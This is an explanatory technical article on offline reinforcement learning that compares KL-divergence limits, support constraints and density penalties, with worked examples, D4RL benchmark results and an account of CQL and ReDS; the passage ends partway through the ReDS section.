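# Keeping a learned policy close to its data: KL limits, support constraints and density constraints

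## Why must a policy learned from recorded data stay close to that data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns online, by acting, observing what follows and adjusting, many thousands of times over. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program must find a better way of deciding without trying anything out. It learns only from a fixed dataset of decisions that people or other programs made, together with their consequences. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical treatment is a natural case, because hospitals hold records of what physicians did and how patients fared, and no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

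A policy learned from recorded data is meant to do better than whoever produced the data. To do that, it must act differently from them, but the data contain little evidence about how different actions would turn out. Most offline methods therefore limit how far the learned policy may move from the recorded behaviour, often by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Such a limit also keeps the policy close to the habits of the people or programs it learns from, including the bad ones. Much of the research on alternatives tries to give the policy more freedom to depart from those habits while still protecting it from actions the data contain little evidence about.

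### Learning values from a fixed dataset

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, is a standard test problem. At each time step, the *state* s is a list of 17 numbers giving the positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints. The *action* a is six numbers, one torque for each joint. The simulator then produces a next state s′ and a *reward* r, which increases with forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run. Learning algorithms usually discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, such as 0.99, for every time step of delay.

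An offline dataset consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The policy that chose the recorded actions is the *behaviour policy*, β. It may be a single program, a person or a mixture of many policies, and the learner often cannot access its action probabilities. The policy being trained is the *learned policy*, π.

Many methods work through a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A neural network usually represents it, and the Bellman equation supplies the training signal:

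Q(s, a) = r + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over next states s′ and over actions a′ that π takes there)

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. In a *Bellman update*, the algorithm takes a recorded transition, computes this sum as a target using the network's current estimates, and adjusts the network to move Q(s, a) towards it. An actor-critic method alternates this update with one that adjusts the policy (the actor) to choose actions with a high Q. Q-learning has no separate actor and uses the largest available Q(s′, a′) in the target.

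Each transition in the dataset contains s, a, r and s′, but the next action a′ comes from the learned policy π. Offline learning with Q-functions is difficult because the behavior policy β may never have taken a′ in state s′.

### How maximising a learned value goes wrong

Suppose that in some state s′ the dataset contains only actions close to one torque setting, and that these are truly worth 50. The network estimates their values well. It also outputs a value for every other torque setting, but no data constrains those estimates, so they depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Some may be 30 and others 70, while the true value of all of them is 5. The actor is trained to find actions with a high Q, so it moves to the setting with the estimate of 70.

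In the preceding state s, the reward is 1, so the correct target for the recorded action is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The algorithm instead computes 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3. After the network fits this target, its value for a recorded action in a well-covered state is almost 20 too high. One state further back, the target is 70.6. Because the same network weights produce all the values, raising some of them can also raise the estimate for the untried action in s′ that caused the error, which makes the next round of targets even higher.

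Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error* and attributed it to several related causes. The simplest is missing data, as in the example. The second is that, in a stochastic environment, a finite dataset misrepresents how likely each next state is after an action. The third applies even where data exist. Training weights each transition by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the network fits poorly at state-action pairs that β rarely visited but π visits often.

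Extrapolation error can go in either direction, but an algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to select overestimates. If ten actions have the same true value and their estimates carry independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average about 1.5 above the true value. Online, this does limited harm and can even help, because the program tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward, and lowers the estimate in the next update. Offline, the program can't try the action, so it never gets the observation that would correct the estimate.

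Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote down how the error accumulates. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate after k rounds and the optimal value, and δₖ(s, a) the fresh error that the k-th round adds by failing to match its own target. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of the average of ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Each round carries over the previous round's error, multiplied by γ. If every round adds an error of δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times δ when γ is 0.99. The maximum in the formula is taken over all actions, including those without data, for which δ is likely to be large because training never reduces it directly. Kumar and colleagues call these *out-of-distribution actions*, meaning actions that β never or almost never takes in the given state.

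### Evidence that this happens in practice

The best-known demonstration comes from the same 2019 paper. Kumar and colleagues took soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that does well on HalfCheetah when it can collect its own data, and trained it only on recordings of an expert policy. The resulting policies had negative returns, while a robot that does nothing earns about zero. Yet the learned Q-values predicted returns so high that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale.

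More expert data does little to correct the inflated Q-values, because they belong to actions that the expert avoids, and the extra data adds next to nothing about those actions. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019), a blog account of the work, compares runs on 10,000 and 100,000 expert samples and reports that none succeeded. In some runs the Q-values diverged, and in others they settled at wrong values. The return first improved and then fell during training, which resembles overfitting, where a model memorises a small sample and fails elsewhere. But overfitting should ease as the sample grows, and here the failure persisted with ten times as much data.

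A result from one algorithm on one task is weak evidence, and expert data is an especially hard case because an expert's actions vary so little. An earlier experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues isolates the cause better. They trained two agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm (DDPG, another actor-critic method). The first agent chose the actions, and the second learned from the same stream of data but never acted. In every trial the second agent did much worse, and its value estimates were unstable while the first agent's stayed steady. The algorithm and the data were identical, so the gap has to come from whether an agent can test its own overestimates. An agent that never acted also failed when trained on a million expert transitions, and on a million transitions collected with heavy random noise to cover as many actions as possible.

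The problem also occurs when actions are discrete choices rather than continuous torques. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) covers Atari games, where the program picks from a short list of joystick moves, and reports that existing algorithms did worse offline than the policy that had produced the data. The algorithms with the best scores also had the most stable value estimates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same diagnosis but trains the Q-function to give low values to unfamiliar actions, without an explicit limit on the policy.

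If out-of-distribution actions cause the failure, it should shrink when there are none. Kumar and colleagues tested this with data from a completely random policy, under which all actions are equally likely. Ordinary actor-critic training, with no constraint, often did well on it. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, though the noisy Hopper data, on which training still failed, fits it a little less well. Noise around one policy's choices evidently covers much less of a many-dimensional action space than uniformly random choices do.

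Closeness to the data also matters after training, when the policy runs. The Q-function is trained only on recorded states, but a policy that acts differently from β will drift into states that the dataset does not contain and make further mistakes there. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known bound for pure imitation. If a policy copies perfect decisions but errs with probability e on states like those in the data, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²e. If the learner can collect correct labels in the states it reaches, the bound grows only as He. With H = 1,000 and e = 0.001, the second bound is about one mistake, while the first is about 1,000, which is every step and therefore guarantees nothing. Limiting the divergence between π and β also limits the drift in states, although Levine and colleagues describe the available bound on that drift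 as very loose.

### What "close" can mean

If every a′ that enters a Bellman target is an action the Q-function was trained on in similar states, its errors stay at the ordinary level of supervised learning and should not build up. This is a reason for π to avoid unfamiliar actions, but not a reason for it to resemble β in any other way, which the KL limit also requires.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not symmetric, so for a given state there are two versions:

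KL(π‖β) = average, over actions that π takes, of log π(a|s) − log β(a|s)

KL(β‖π) = average, over actions that β takes, of log β(a|s) − log π(a|s)

For example, in a state with two actions, β might go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The table gives both divergences (in natural logarithms) for four possible learned policies π, along with the average of −log β(a|s) over the actions π takes.

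| Learned policy | KL(π‖β) | KL(β‖π) | Average of −log β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 0.9, right 0.1 (a copy of β) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Left 0.5, right 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Always left | 0.11 | infinite | 0.11 |
| Always right | 2.30 | infinite | 2.30 |

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from recordings, trains π to give the recorded actions a high probability. This amounts to minimising KL(β‖π), since the log β term in that formula does not depend on π. The divergence is infinite if π gives zero probability to any action that β takes, so it is infinite for a policy that always goes left, even though left is β's most common action. It can stay small when π adds actions that β never takes. If β always went left and π went right once in a hundred times, KL(β‖π) would be only 0.01.

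A KL limit in offline reinforcement learning normally uses the other direction, KL(π‖β), because it rules out actions that β never takes. In the case just described, π steps right one time in a hundred and β never does, so KL(π‖β) is infinite. The network has no data from which to learn the value of that step. Computing KL(π‖β) requires β's probability at the actions π takes, which the learner has to estimate when β is unknown.

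The last column of the table shows what else affects KL(π‖β), which equals the average of −log β(a|s) over π's actions minus the *entropy* of π, a measure of how spread out π's choices are. For the even split that is 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51. The first term is large when π takes actions that are rare under β. The second lowers the divergence for policies that spread their choices, even if spreading them doesn't help. Levine and colleagues give the example of a uniformly random behaviour policy. No action is then out of distribution, and an unconstrained algorithm can do very well. But a policy that always takes the single best of n equally likely actions has a KL(π‖β) of log n, or 6.9 for a thousand actions, so a tight KL limit would force the learner to keep acting largely at random.

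When actions are continuous, as torques are, the probability of any exact action is zero, so β(a|s) stands for a *density*, which is the probability per unit of action range near a. The *support* of β in a state is the set of actions with a density above zero. Taken literally, this definition is often useless, because the bell-shaped distributions that researchers fit to actions have a positive density everywhere, which puts every action in the support. The working definition therefore uses a threshold ε, and Kumar and colleagues require π(a|s) to be zero wherever β(a|s) is at or below ε. In the two-action example, a threshold of 0.05 permits all four policies in the table, while a threshold of 0.2 permits only "always left".

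With these terms the main families of constraint fit in a sentence each:

- A *distribution-matching constraint*, such as a KL limit, requires π to take actions in roughly the same proportions as β.
- A *support constraint* requires π to use only actions whose probability under β exceeds the threshold, in whatever proportions it likes.
- A *density penalty* charges π a cost of −log β(a|s) for each action, so that rarer actions cost more, without requiring π to be as spread out as β.

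In the table, KL(π‖β) is lowest for the exact copy of β, while the density penalty is lowest for "always left", which takes β's most likely action every time.

The original papers use the phrase "density constraint" in two nearly opposite ways. Some authors mean a constraint that makes the density of π match the density of β, which is distribution matching. Kumar and colleagues use "density" in this way when they describe KL divergence as measuring similarity in density and contrast it with support. Others mean a constraint that keeps π out of regions where β's density is low, which leaves π free to concentrate anywhere else. A finding that "density constraints are too strict" applies only to the first kind.

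### The D4RL datasets and their scores

Most comparisons between constraints use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020, *D4RL*) released it with simulators for testing the trained policies. Its locomotion tasks are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d (a two-legged walker), each with several datasets that differ in which policies produced the data. The standard harder test is AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze.

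| Dataset | How the authors produced it | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A randomly initialised policy acts | 1 million |
| Medium | SAC trains online, stops early, and the half-trained policy acts | 1 million |
| Medium-replay | Everything that SAC experienced on its way to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts expert data and weaker data | 2 million |
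| AntMaze | A goal-reaching policy follows waypoints from a planner | 1 million |

The mixtures matter most for studying constraints. In medium-expert data, β is an average of a good policy and a worse one, so a learned policy that matches β's proportions keeps some of the worse one's actions. Fu and colleagues included such mixtures partly because they expected methods that hold π near β to fail when the data contain poor runs. AntMaze instead tests whether the learner can join pieces of different runs into a route that no single run followed, since the recorded runs in its "play" and "diverse" versions mostly head for places other than the test goal. Cloning scored zero on all the medium and large mazes in the original results.

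Each score equals 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return). For the locomotion tasks, the random return comes from actions drawn uniformly at random, and the expert return comes from a SAC agent trained online. On HalfCheetah these returns are about −280 and 12,135, so a cloned policy with a return of 4,196 scores 36.1. In AntMaze the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the score is in effect the percentage of runs that succeed.

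The original D4RL results repeat the HalfCheetah demonstration on more datasets, because they include SAC trained offline with no constraint. On the HalfCheetah medium data, SAC scored −4.3, slightly worse than random, while cloning scored 36.1. Cloning beat SAC on all nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets, but SAC beat cloning on all three random datasets. That fits the account of out-of-distribution actions, though only the HalfCheetah margin (30.5 against 2.1) is large, and a clone of a random policy is not hard to beat.

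D4RL is old for this field but still in daily use. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses its medium and medium-expert locomotion data. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still call it the default offline benchmark, but note that it depends on unmaintained simulator software. They have regenerated its tasks on current software, but the new data differ from the old and some scores are not comparable. The regenerated point-maze tasks use different reference returns from D4RL's Maze2D. Minari's separate locomotion datasets define a score of 100 using a stronger expert than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so the same score represents a higher return.

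Their baseline results cover six algorithms: two forms of cloning and four methods designed to handle unfamiliar actions. They no longer include unconstrained actor-critic training, which Fu and colleagues included in 2020. The new scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run. Finding that checkpoint requires testing the policy in the simulator, which someone with only a dataset cannot do, so the scores are somewhat higher than offline use would give.

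## How much improvement does a KL limit give up?

The best policy under a KL limit has an exact formula, so we can calculate by hand, one state at a time, how much reward the limit gives up. This loss depends mostly on how β distributes probability over actions, and it is small when β already takes good actions often. When the best action is rare, or is one of many that β takes equally often, a moderate limit can give up half or more of the available reward.

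### The best policy under the limit

The calculation compares actions by their *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of a policy's actions in state s. An action with a positive advantage is better than that average. Suppose the advantages are known, and let ε be the largest KL(π‖β) allowed in a state. (The literature also uses ε for the threshold in a support constraint, which is a different quantity.) The task is to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximize the average advantage, subject to that limit and to the probabilities adding up to 1.

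The standard method puts a price λ on each unit of divergence and a second price ν on the sum of the probabilities. At the best policy, a small change in any π(a|s) brings no further gain, so for every action

A(s, a) − λ · [log π(a|s) − log β(a|s) + 1] − ν = 0

Solving for π gives

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, give the derivation in full and note that it largely follows a 2010 method, relative entropy policy search.

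The formula multiplies each of β's action probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's advantage. If one action's advantage is higher than another's by 1, its odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. A tight limit corresponds to a large λ. As λ grows without bound, the factors all approach 1 and the method reduces to plain behaviour cloning, as Wang, Novikov and colleagues point out in *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020).

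For the policy to meet the same KL limit ε in every state, λ has to differ from state to state. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the right λ for each state as the one that minimises λε + λ log Σ β(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/λ), where the sum runs over actions. Practical algorithms instead fix one λ for all states, which turns the limit into a penalty and causes further problems when β varies more in some states than in others.

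The exponential factor is always positive and finite, so π gives nonzero probability to exactly the same actions as β. This keeps π from taking actions that β never takes, as offline learning requires, but it also leaves some probability on every bad action that β takes, unless the limit is so loose that it no longer binds.

### How weighted cloning imposes the limit

The formula contains β(a|s), which the learner usually does not know. Peng and colleagues remove it in a second step. They write π* for the ideal policy above and train a network πθ to minimise KL(π*‖πθ). The only part of this divergence that depends on the network is the average of −log πθ(a|s) over π*'s actions. An average over π*'s actions equals an average over β's actions with weights exp(A/λ)/Z, and the recorded actions are samples from β. So, leaving out Z, the network only has to maximise

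average over recorded (s, a) of exp(A(s, a)/λ) · log πθ(a|s)

This method, *advantage-weighted cloning*, trains the network to imitate every recorded action, with more weight on the better ones. The data impose the divergence limit implicitly, because the more often β took an action, the more often the network is trained to imitate it. The objective therefore needs no explicit limit and no estimate of β's probabilities.

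The direction of the second divergence matters because minimising KL(πθ‖π*), rather than KL(π*‖πθ), would require Q-values and β's log-probabilities at actions the network proposes, some of which may not be in the dataset. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives both versions.

Three well-known algorithms use these weights. AWR, by Peng and colleagues, estimates advantages from the returns in the dataset, so it never needs the value of an unrecorded action. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) and CRR (Wang and colleagues) are nearly the same method and came out in the same month. Both train a Q-function for the current policy with Bellman updates, which use the data more efficiently than observed returns do. Their policies learn only from recorded actions, but their Bellman targets still contain actions a′ drawn from π, so extrapolation error can still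 enter if π strays from the data.

The method is attractive mainly because it turns policy training into ordinary supervised learning. Peng and colleagues tested AWR on fixed datasets, each containing a million steps recorded from a policy that SAC had trained online. AWR matched or beat the policies that produced the data, and did about as well as two algorithms that were more complicated and designed for offline use. These conditions favoured a KL limit, because a policy loses little by having to stay close to a good demonstrator.

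Some of the method's failures have nothing to do with the limit, and they are easy to confuse with it:

- AWR measures how good an action is if β takes over afterwards, so it improves on β by one step only. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods as simple and stable but sometimes limited in the performance they finally reach.
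- Observed returns mix skill with luck. Wang and colleagues give the example of a choice between a lever that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance and a lever that always pays 0.9, where two thirds of the recorded pulls are on the first. Lucky pulls of the first lever then make up a third of the data, as do all pulls of the second, and the lucky pulls get the larger weight. AWR ends up preferring the worse lever at every λ.
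- The network may be unable to represent π*. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL*, trained AWAC on demonstrations that pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. A single bell curve that covers both routes also covers the gap between them, and most of the actions it produced were outside the data and led to failure.

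The lever example also shows the effect of the KL limit when luck plays no part. With the correct average values, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights favour the better lever only when λ is below about 0.58. Above that, the worse lever still gets more weight because β pulled it twice as often. A more flexible policy can help with the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues use the same weights to train diffusion and flow models, which can represent several separate clusters of actions, and they need no separate model of β.

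Implementations also depart from the formula in small ways. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because a few very large ones can destabilise training. Wang and colleagues offer a cruder alternative that gives weight 1 to actions with a positive advantage and 0 to the rest. This filter removes actions entirely and sets no limit on KL divergence. If a tenth of β's actions pass it, the resulting policy's KL divergence from β is 2.30. In simulated control tasks, the filter did better than the exponential weights on five of the six easier tasks and worse on two of the three harder ones.

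### Two examples with a budget of half a nat

Consider a state with ten actions that β takes equally often. One of them earns a reward of 1 and the other nine earn nothing, so β earns 0.1 on average. A policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. (The nat is the unit that natural logarithms give.)

Now suppose the limit is 0.5 nats. The formula treats the nine useless actions alike, so the policy is fixed by a single number p, the probability of the best action. It has to satisfy

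p · ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.9) = 0.5

The solution is p ≈ 0.495. The best policy under the limit therefore chooses actions that earn no reward about half the time, even if the dataset contains thousands of examples of each of those actions earning none.

If β takes the best action with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, p falls to about 0.38. The table shows how often the best policy can take the best action under other budgets.

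| KL budget (nats) | β takes the best action 10% of the time | β takes the best action 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Needed to take it always | 2.30 | 3.00 |

A tight limit still allows a good deal of improvement over β. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the reward more than doubles in the first column and more than triples in the second. The policy still falls short of the best possible reward, and how much that matters depends on what the other actions earn. If the other nine each earned 0.9 instead of nothing, taking them half the time would lower the average reward by only 0.05 compared with always taking the best action.

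Shortfalls also build up over a sequence of decisions. Levine and colleagues reproduce an example in which the learner has to walk along a line to a goal, while β strongly prefers to step the other way. In their illustration, the learner finds the best policy under a support constraint but not under a distribution-matching constraint. They give no numbers, but we can get some from the ten-action calculation. Suppose the goal is ten cells to the right, there is a wall at the start, and β steps right 10% of the time. Under a limit of 0.5 nats, the policy can step right 49.5% of the time, so it steps left about as often as right. It needs about 118 steps on average to reach the goal, which is far fewer than the several billion β would need but about twelve times the ten steps the best policy takes.

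A looser KL limit allows more improvement, but Mao et al. (2023) explain that it also means a smaller λ, which magnifies errors in the estimated advantages. In the ten-action state, a limit of 0.5 nats multiplies an action's weight by about 9 for each extra unit of estimated reward. At 2 nats, the multiplier is about 175. If the learner overrates a useless action by one unit, that action gets the same multiplier as the best action.

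### Why the limit penalises decisiveness

KL(π‖β) is the average of −log β over π's actions, minus π's entropy. The two budget examples show how differently these terms can contribute.

In the ten-action state, −log β is 2.30 for every action, so the log β part is 2.30 for every policy. The limit of 0.5 nats is therefore equivalent to requiring that π's entropy be at least 1.80 nats, roughly the entropy of an even choice among six actions. In this state, the limit only forces the policy to act at random.

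Levine and colleagues make the strongest case against KL limits using a uniformly random behaviour policy. They argue that a good constraint should let a policy concentrate on a few of the actions that are common in the data.

When the best action is rare, the log β part does more of the work. Suppose β takes the best action 5% of the time and one other action 95% of the time. Always taking the best one costs 3.00 nats, and all of it comes from rarity. Rarity is at least related to having too little evidence, but the relation is loose, because KL divergence depends on proportions and not on counts. An action that β took once in 20 visits to a state costs 3.00 nats, and so does one that it took 1,000 times in 20,000 visits. The learner knows very little about the first and a great deal about the second. (Dropping the entropy part, which gives the density penalty, leaves this problem in place.)

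There is an argument for the entropy part. Peng and colleagues' derivation averages advantages over the states that β visited, but the trained policy will visit different ones. The approximation is good while the two policies are close, and a policy that always picks the same one of ten equally common actions is not close to β. After ten such choices, it has followed a path that β would follow once in ten billion attempts. The data may contain nothing from the states at the end of that path, even if they cover every action at its start.

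The risk from drifting into unfamiliar states varies with the task. Where many different paths lead through similar states, as they do for a running robot, a policy with little randomness may still stay in familiar states. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2019 that unconstrained actor-critic training succeeded on data from a uniformly random policy, which suggests that drift is often tolerable in such tasks. Even where drift is dangerous, capping KL divergence in every state is an imprecise way to control it, because the cap requires the same randomness in states where any action leads somewhere familiar.

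An experiment by Mao and colleagues fits the argument. They trained AWR, AWAC and their own support-constrained algorithm on D4RL data with the same strong constraint setting, and ran each stage of training to convergence. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, AWR and AWAC showed almost no improvement over β, while the support-constrained policy improved clearly. However, they chose the setting to bring out this difference, and weakening the constraint at first raised the returns of both AWAC and their own method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tight KL limit can keep a policy near a bad β, but weaker evidence about the effect of a well-tuned limit.

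### What the general bounds add

Mao and colleagues also try to prove that KL limits are restrictive in general. Their 2023 result covers any policy whose KL(π‖β) is at most ε in every state. If each reward lies between 0 and R_max, then

return of π ≤ return of β + R_max · √ε / (√2 · (1 − γ)²)

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound that also covers limits on KL(β‖π). Rewritten for the same limit ε, it is

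return of π ≤ return of β + √2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

The newer constant is twice the older one. Both proofs add up the differences between β's and π's action probabilities, but the 2023 proof leaves out a factor of 2 when it converts this sum into the standard distance between distributions. The 2023 bound is still valid because values cannot be negative here, so the gap in return depends on only half of that sum, and this half cancels the missing factor of 2.

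Both bounds are informative only at very small KL limits. No policy can have a return above R_max/(1 − γ), so a bound on the improvement is informative only if it is below that figure. For the 2025 bound, ε must be less than (1 − γ)²/2, which is 0.00005 nats at the usual γ of 0.99. The 2023 bound is slightly better, being informative below 0.0002 nats. In the ten-action state, a KL limit of 0.00005 nats would let the probability of the best action rise from 0.100 to 0.103. At 0.5 nats, the 2025 bound rules out only improvements of more than a hundred times the highest possible return.

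The bounds are this loose because the proofs assume that every change in β's choices alters the value of everything that follows by the largest possible amount, and each factor of 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the bound by 100. Better mathematics could tighten the constants, but probably not enough to show that KL limits always give up a lot of improvement, because in some tasks they don't. In the walk along the line, suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, discounted by 0.99 per step. Then β earns practically nothing, the best policy earns 0.90, and the policy limited to 0.5 nats earns at least 0.30. A general bound has to allow for gains like this. The evidence that KL limits can give up a lot of improvement therefore comes almost entirely from worked examples and experiments.

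If the advantages of β's actions in a state follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best policy within a KL limit of ε has an average gain of exactly σ√(2ε). A limit of half a nat then allows an improvement of one standard deviation, and doubling the improvement requires four times the limit. For other distributions the formula is an approximation that works best when ε is small. In the ten-action state, where σ is 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 0.13 for a limit of a tenth of a nat, and the true gain is 0.16. The gain from a given KL limit therefore depends on σ, which measures how much the quality of β's actions varies in that state.

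## Why can one constraint strength not suit every state?

Fixing one λ for the whole dataset is reasonable if β's behaviour is about equally varied in every state, but recorded behaviour often isn't. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, but when joining a highway, some merge quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce *heteroskedastic* data, in which β almost always takes the same action in some states and varies its actions widely in others. Such data are likely when a dataset pools the behaviour of several people or programs that act alike in some situations but not in others.

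In the driving data, everyone stops at the light, but few merge like the best drivers. A policy learned from this data needs a tight constraint at the light so that it stops reliably, and a loose one when merging so that it can favor the few good merges over the typical ones.

### A maze of rooms and corridors

Singh and colleagues built a small 24-by-16 grid maze with the same structure, in which narrow corridors join wide rooms. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it earns a reward of 1 only at the goal. In the corridors, β always moves towards the goal. In the rooms, where a wrong step rarely hits a wall, β heads away from the exit 80% of the time and takes each of the other four actions, including the right one, about 5% of the time.

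Neither AWR nor conservative Q-learning (CQL) reached the goal at any constraint strength tested, even though both were tuned by running the policies in the maze. With a strong constraint, the agent copied β's wandering and got stuck in the rooms. With a weak one, it hit the corridor walls more often. β never hits those walls in the data, but the network receives each cell as a list of 50 numbers that resembles the lists for neighbouring cells. It can therefore carry over a high value for a sideways step from a cell where the step is safe to one where it isn't.

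Singh and colleagues point out that careful tuning of the constraint strength would be enough in a problem with only one state. The difficulty arises because the same strength has to be used in both the rooms and the corridors.

### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

CQL constrains the policy indirectly, through the Q-values. To the usual squared Bellman error it adds the term

α · (average Q over π's actions − average Q over recorded actions)

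so training lowers the values of actions that π takes and raises those of actions in the data. If the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the minimum is easy to find. Setting the derivative to zero gives α(π − β) + β(Q − target) = 0, and therefore

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The value equals its Bellman target only where π takes the action exactly as often as β does. CQL lowers the value of actions that π takes more often than β does and raises the value of those it takes less often, however bad they are. Suppose that in a room of the maze π always takes the right action, which β takes 5% of the time. CQL lowers that action's value by 19α and raises the value of every other action β takes by α. This 20α difference pushes π back towards β's proportions.

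The average of π/β − 1 over π's actions is the chi-squared divergence between π and β, written D(π, β) below. CQL therefore imposes a distribution-matching constraint without having to estimate β's probabilities. This divergence grows faster than KL(π‖β) for rare actions. If π always takes an action that β takes 5% of the time, the KL divergence is 3.00 and D is 19. CQL multiplies D by the same α in every state.

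A room and a corridor, each with two actions, show why no single α works. Suppose the learner maximises the average estimated reward minus αD. In the room, β leaves 5% of the time, and leaving is truly worth 1 more than the other action. In the corridor, β steps into the wall 1% of the time, and the network wrongly rates this 1 higher than going forward. If β takes the higher-rated action with probability p, the policy that maximises this objective takes it with probability p + p(1 − p)/(2α), capped at 1.

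| α | Takes the way out of the room | Hits the corridor wall, per step | Completes ten corridor steps without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 82% |

If α is low enough for the agent to leave the room, it can hardly get through the corridor, but if α is high enough for the corridor, the agent goes the wrong way in the room nine times out of ten. Setting α to 0.025 in rooms and 0.5 in corridors would avoid most of this problem. A support constraint with a threshold of 2% would too, because it permits the way out of the room and forbids the step into the wall.

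### A measure of unevenness

The theory of offline learning usually describes how well a dataset suits a policy by its *concentrability*, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often the dataset contains them. That ratio depends on the worst case alone and not on how much the policy's departures from β vary between states. Singh and colleagues therefore define *differential concentrability*:

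C_diff = average over pairs of states s₁, s₂ that π visits of ( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )²

Here D(s) is the divergence between π and β in state s, and μ(s) is the share of the dataset recorded in that state. If the dataset covers all states equally, C_diff is zero for a policy that departs from β by the same amount everywhere, even a large amount. C_diff is large for a policy that copies β in the corridors and departs from it in the rooms. Uneven coverage of the states also raises C_diff, because the formula divides by μ.

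Their main theorem uses C_diff to limit what a distribution-matching constraint can safely achieve. Let ζ be the largest loss relative to β that the user will accept. With high probability, the improvement over β is at most ζ⁺, even with the best choice of α:

ζ⁺ = max over α of h(α)/(1 − γ)²

subject to c/(1 − γ)² · √(C_diff/N) − α/(1 − γ) · (average D over the states π visits) ≤ ζ

N is the number of recorded transitions, h is a function that decreases as α grows, and c depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the confidence required. The term with C_diff represents the risk of learning from limited data. This risk is high when the policy departs from β very unevenly. Keeping it within ζ then requires a larger α, which lowers h(α) and therefore the possible improvement.

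This does not prove that such methods fail, because the condition on ζ comes from a worst-case guarantee, and a policy can do well in practice even where the guarantee is poor. The paper's explanation also assumes that α times the average D increases with α. In the two-action example, it decreases once α is above 0.025, because D shrinks as 1/α². A larger α also reduces C_diff in that example, so the conclusion may still hold, but the experiments are better evidence for it.

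### How ReDS loosens the penalty

The conference version of the paper, *ReDS* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), is named after its remedy, "reweighting distribution constraints to support". ReDS compares π with a reweighted version of β instead of β itself. If π takes only actions that β also takes, some reweighting of β matches π exactly, and the divergence is zero. No reweighting can give any probability to an action that β never takes, so the penalty on those actions remains.

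Raising the values of actions drawn from a reweighted β would be risky, because errors in estimating β could raise the value of an unfamiliar action. ReDS changes which values training lowers instead. Half of the downward pressure still falls on π's actions, and the other half falls on the actions of a second policy, ρ, whose job is to find actions that are common in the data but poor. The algorithm trains ρ by advantage-weighted cloning with the sign reversed, giving each recorded action a weight of exp(−A/τ), where τ is a temperature that plays the part of λ. In each round it updates ρ, then the Q-function, then π. The Q-values become

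Q(s, a) = target − α · ((π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / (2β(a|s)) − 1)

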